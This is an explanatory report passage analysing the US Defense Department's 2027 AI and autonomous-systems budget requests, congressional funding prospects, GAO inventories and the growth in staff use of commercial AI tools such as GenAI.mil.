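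DoD again listed autonomous and remotely operated systems separately in 2027, at $54.0 billion, about four times the comparable 2026 figure of $13.4 billion. A new initiative called Drone Dominance accounts for $39.2 billion of the 2027 figure. Without it, the category would total $14.8 billion, only about 10 per cent more than in 2026.

Drone Dominance also covers more than drones. The $39.2 billion includes $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems, $13.5 billion for contested logistics (supplying forces when an enemy is trying to stop it) and $4.3 billion for personnel, exercises and related support. The category may therefore include more kinds of spending than before, as well as more money. DoD also gives a total of $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance, which adds $14.4 billion for defences against drones. Adding that total to the $54.0 billion would count the $39.2 billion twice.

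### What Congress has approved

Congress had not approved the 2027 money when the fiscal year began in October 2026. The $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure and the $39.2 billion for autonomous systems are part of a $350 billion request for mandatory funding, which is separate from the annual spending bills. DoD assumed Congress would provide the $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget legislation by a simple majority.

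By November that looked unlikely. In late October, defense funding and reconciliation were both still on Congress's agenda (Daniels, *FY 2027 Defense Funding*, 2026), and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous systems (Oliverio, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, 2026). A few weeks later Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen" and thought any such bill would have to be smaller (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026).

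The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill moves nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion mandatory request into regular funding, according to the summary in its *Defense, 2027*. The remaining four-fifths or so would still need another source of money. The committee was also sceptical of relying on mandatory funding, arguing in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not bring progress on drones, munitions and its other priorities.

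If reconciliation fails and Congress does not fund the AI Arsenal in another way, DoD will receive at most $12.5 billion of the $58.5 billion it requested. Quoting the larger number as what DoD spends on AI is therefore a mistake.

Enacted amounts are available for two of the budget lines that would grow most. The AI infrastructure line received nothing in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, according to Defence Blog's report on the 2027 defense-wide budget. DAWG, an office that tests autonomous systems with US commandos, had $225.9 million in 2026. DoD wants to give it $54.6 billion in 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Congress gave DoD as a whole about $1 trillion in 2026, but most AI costs are included in larger programmes, so nobody can work out an AI total from that sum.

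### Contracts as a cross-check

Contracts show what DoD has agreed to buy, so they are a useful check on budget requests, but they do not provide a reliable total. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four at DoD. The 13 purchases involved 44 contracts and agreements, so counting contracts would give a total more than three times as high as counting purchases.

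A search for contracts that mention AI would also miss some AI. GAO found that companies sometimes introduced AI that an agency had not specifically asked for. Agencies also obtained some of the more advanced AI through agreements outside the federal acquisition regulations.

GAO used a classified list of over 200 AI-related activities to help choose the four DoD cases. DoD evidently keeps some record of its AI work, although GAO does not describe the list as complete.

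### What the 2021 inventory shows about adoption

Only 17 of the 88 major weapon systems, about one in five, had a clearly identified AI project in the inventory. Research and development made up 88 per cent of the entries, which GAO took as a sign that most of DoD's AI was still in development. Officials from the JAIC and the services said that advanced AI for warfighting was also mostly in development. GAO named Project Maven as one of the few exceptions already in operation.

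That conclusion is probably right for weapons. After Artuu's successful test on the U-2, for example, Air Force officials said it would still need significantly more training before it could work in a real-world environment. The 88 per cent figure is weaker evidence because the inventory left out operations and maintenance.

Funding from the research account also doesn't reliably show whether a system is in use. In the 2027 request, DoD uses the account to pay for upgrades to the F-35 fighter and the B-52 bomber, which have both been in service for years, under the label "operational system development". The JAIC could have counted any AI upgrade it found to aircraft like these as a research entry.

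Research entries also do not predict later use. DoD has long had trouble moving technology from its laboratories into the programmes that buy equipment, and GAO noted that DoD components may shelve technology they have already demonstrated. The technology in some of the 602 research entries may have been shelved too.

Officials did not always know about all the AI the department was using. Some in DoD's research and engineering office told GAO that the department had no deep learning networks in use. That is hard to reconcile with Project Maven, whose software was already finding objects in surveillance video, because most modern image recognition relies on deep learning.

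### The growth in users

The number of people using AI is a more direct measure of adoption, but there is no good figure for 2021. The closest is for Advana, DoD's data analysis platform. A JAIC official told GAO that at least 20,000 staff in 42 DoD organisations were using it in October 2021. Many of them may have been using it for ordinary data analysis rather than AI.

In June 2026 Emil Michael, DoD's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million personnel were using commercial AI tools, up from 80,000 in December 2025. Rogelberg (2026) calculated in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that the newer figure is roughly 43 per cent of DoD's about 3.5 million people. It is unclear whether DoD's count includes people who tried a tool once.

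Much of the increase probably came from easier access. DoD's GenAI.mil platform offers the whole department commercial AI models from leading American companies, which DoD has been adding in phases. Employees are much more likely to try a chatbot if they can open it on a work computer without special permission.

A count of projects would barely reflect this change. Under the JAIC's method, GenAI.mil could count as a single entry, whether it had a thousand users or a million. An inventory of use cases might list it once or list report writing, coding and translation separately.

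DoD's current policy could reduce the number of projects while more people use AI, if several offices replace their own tools with one shared system. In its budget book, DoD describes its AI Arsenal as part of a shift "from scattered projects to a unified national security approach". Its AI strategy of January 2026 set out seven "pace-setting projects", which are meant to show how quickly the department can work and to build the data, computing and skills that other AI projects need. DoD requested an extra $500 million for them in the 2027 mandatory budget, for work that includes intelligence reporting, cyber operations, manufacturing and maintenance.

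The user figures also leave out much of the military's AI. A drone's target-recognition software has few users, and the 1.5 million figure covers only commercial tools. In May 2026 DoD announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, for operational use of their AI on classified networks. The agreements show that DoD wants these tools for more than office work, but it may never publish how many people use them for military operations.

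### Whether more use means better results

DoD officials say AI is already saving time. Michael gave the example of a report to Congress that would take staff 200 hours to write, and said AI could help draft it in five. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, described a short-staffed team that used GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress in about a week. Glassman said the team called it their best report in five years.

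Both examples come from officials who were promoting the technology, and the team that wrote the report judged its quality. The saving would also be small for a department of this size. Congress required about 1,400 reports from DoD in 2020. If AI saved 195 hours on every one, it would save about 273,000 hours a year, or the work of roughly 130 full-time employees. Savings on other tasks could add much more, but Michael's example does not show how much.

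Rogelberg questions the quality of the work and points out that fewer than half of DoD's people use the tools. The criticism about adoption is weak, because going from 80,000 users to 1.5 million in about six months is very fast for such a large organisation. The doubt about quality is more serious. Rogelberg cites Goldman Sachs analysts who found that AI saved workers up to an hour a day but raised productivity only modestly or not at all. The analysts blamed low adoption across the economy, so DoD might do better as more of its staff use the tools. Time saved on a first draft is also worth less if someone else has to correct its mistakes.

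The effect on military operations is harder still to judge. Faster paperwork may free staff for other work, but it does not show that AI helps a commander choose the right target or keeps more aircraft ready to fly. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, reported in 2019 that DoD had no metrics to assess progress toward its AI goals. GAO later recommended performance indicators for AI, and DoD agreed.

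In April 2026, GAO reported that DoD was not systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases because its policies did not require it to. DoD agreed to change this. Records of what worked would help measure AI's military effect, but DoD would also need comparisons, such as exercises in which some units use an AI system and similar units do the same job without it.
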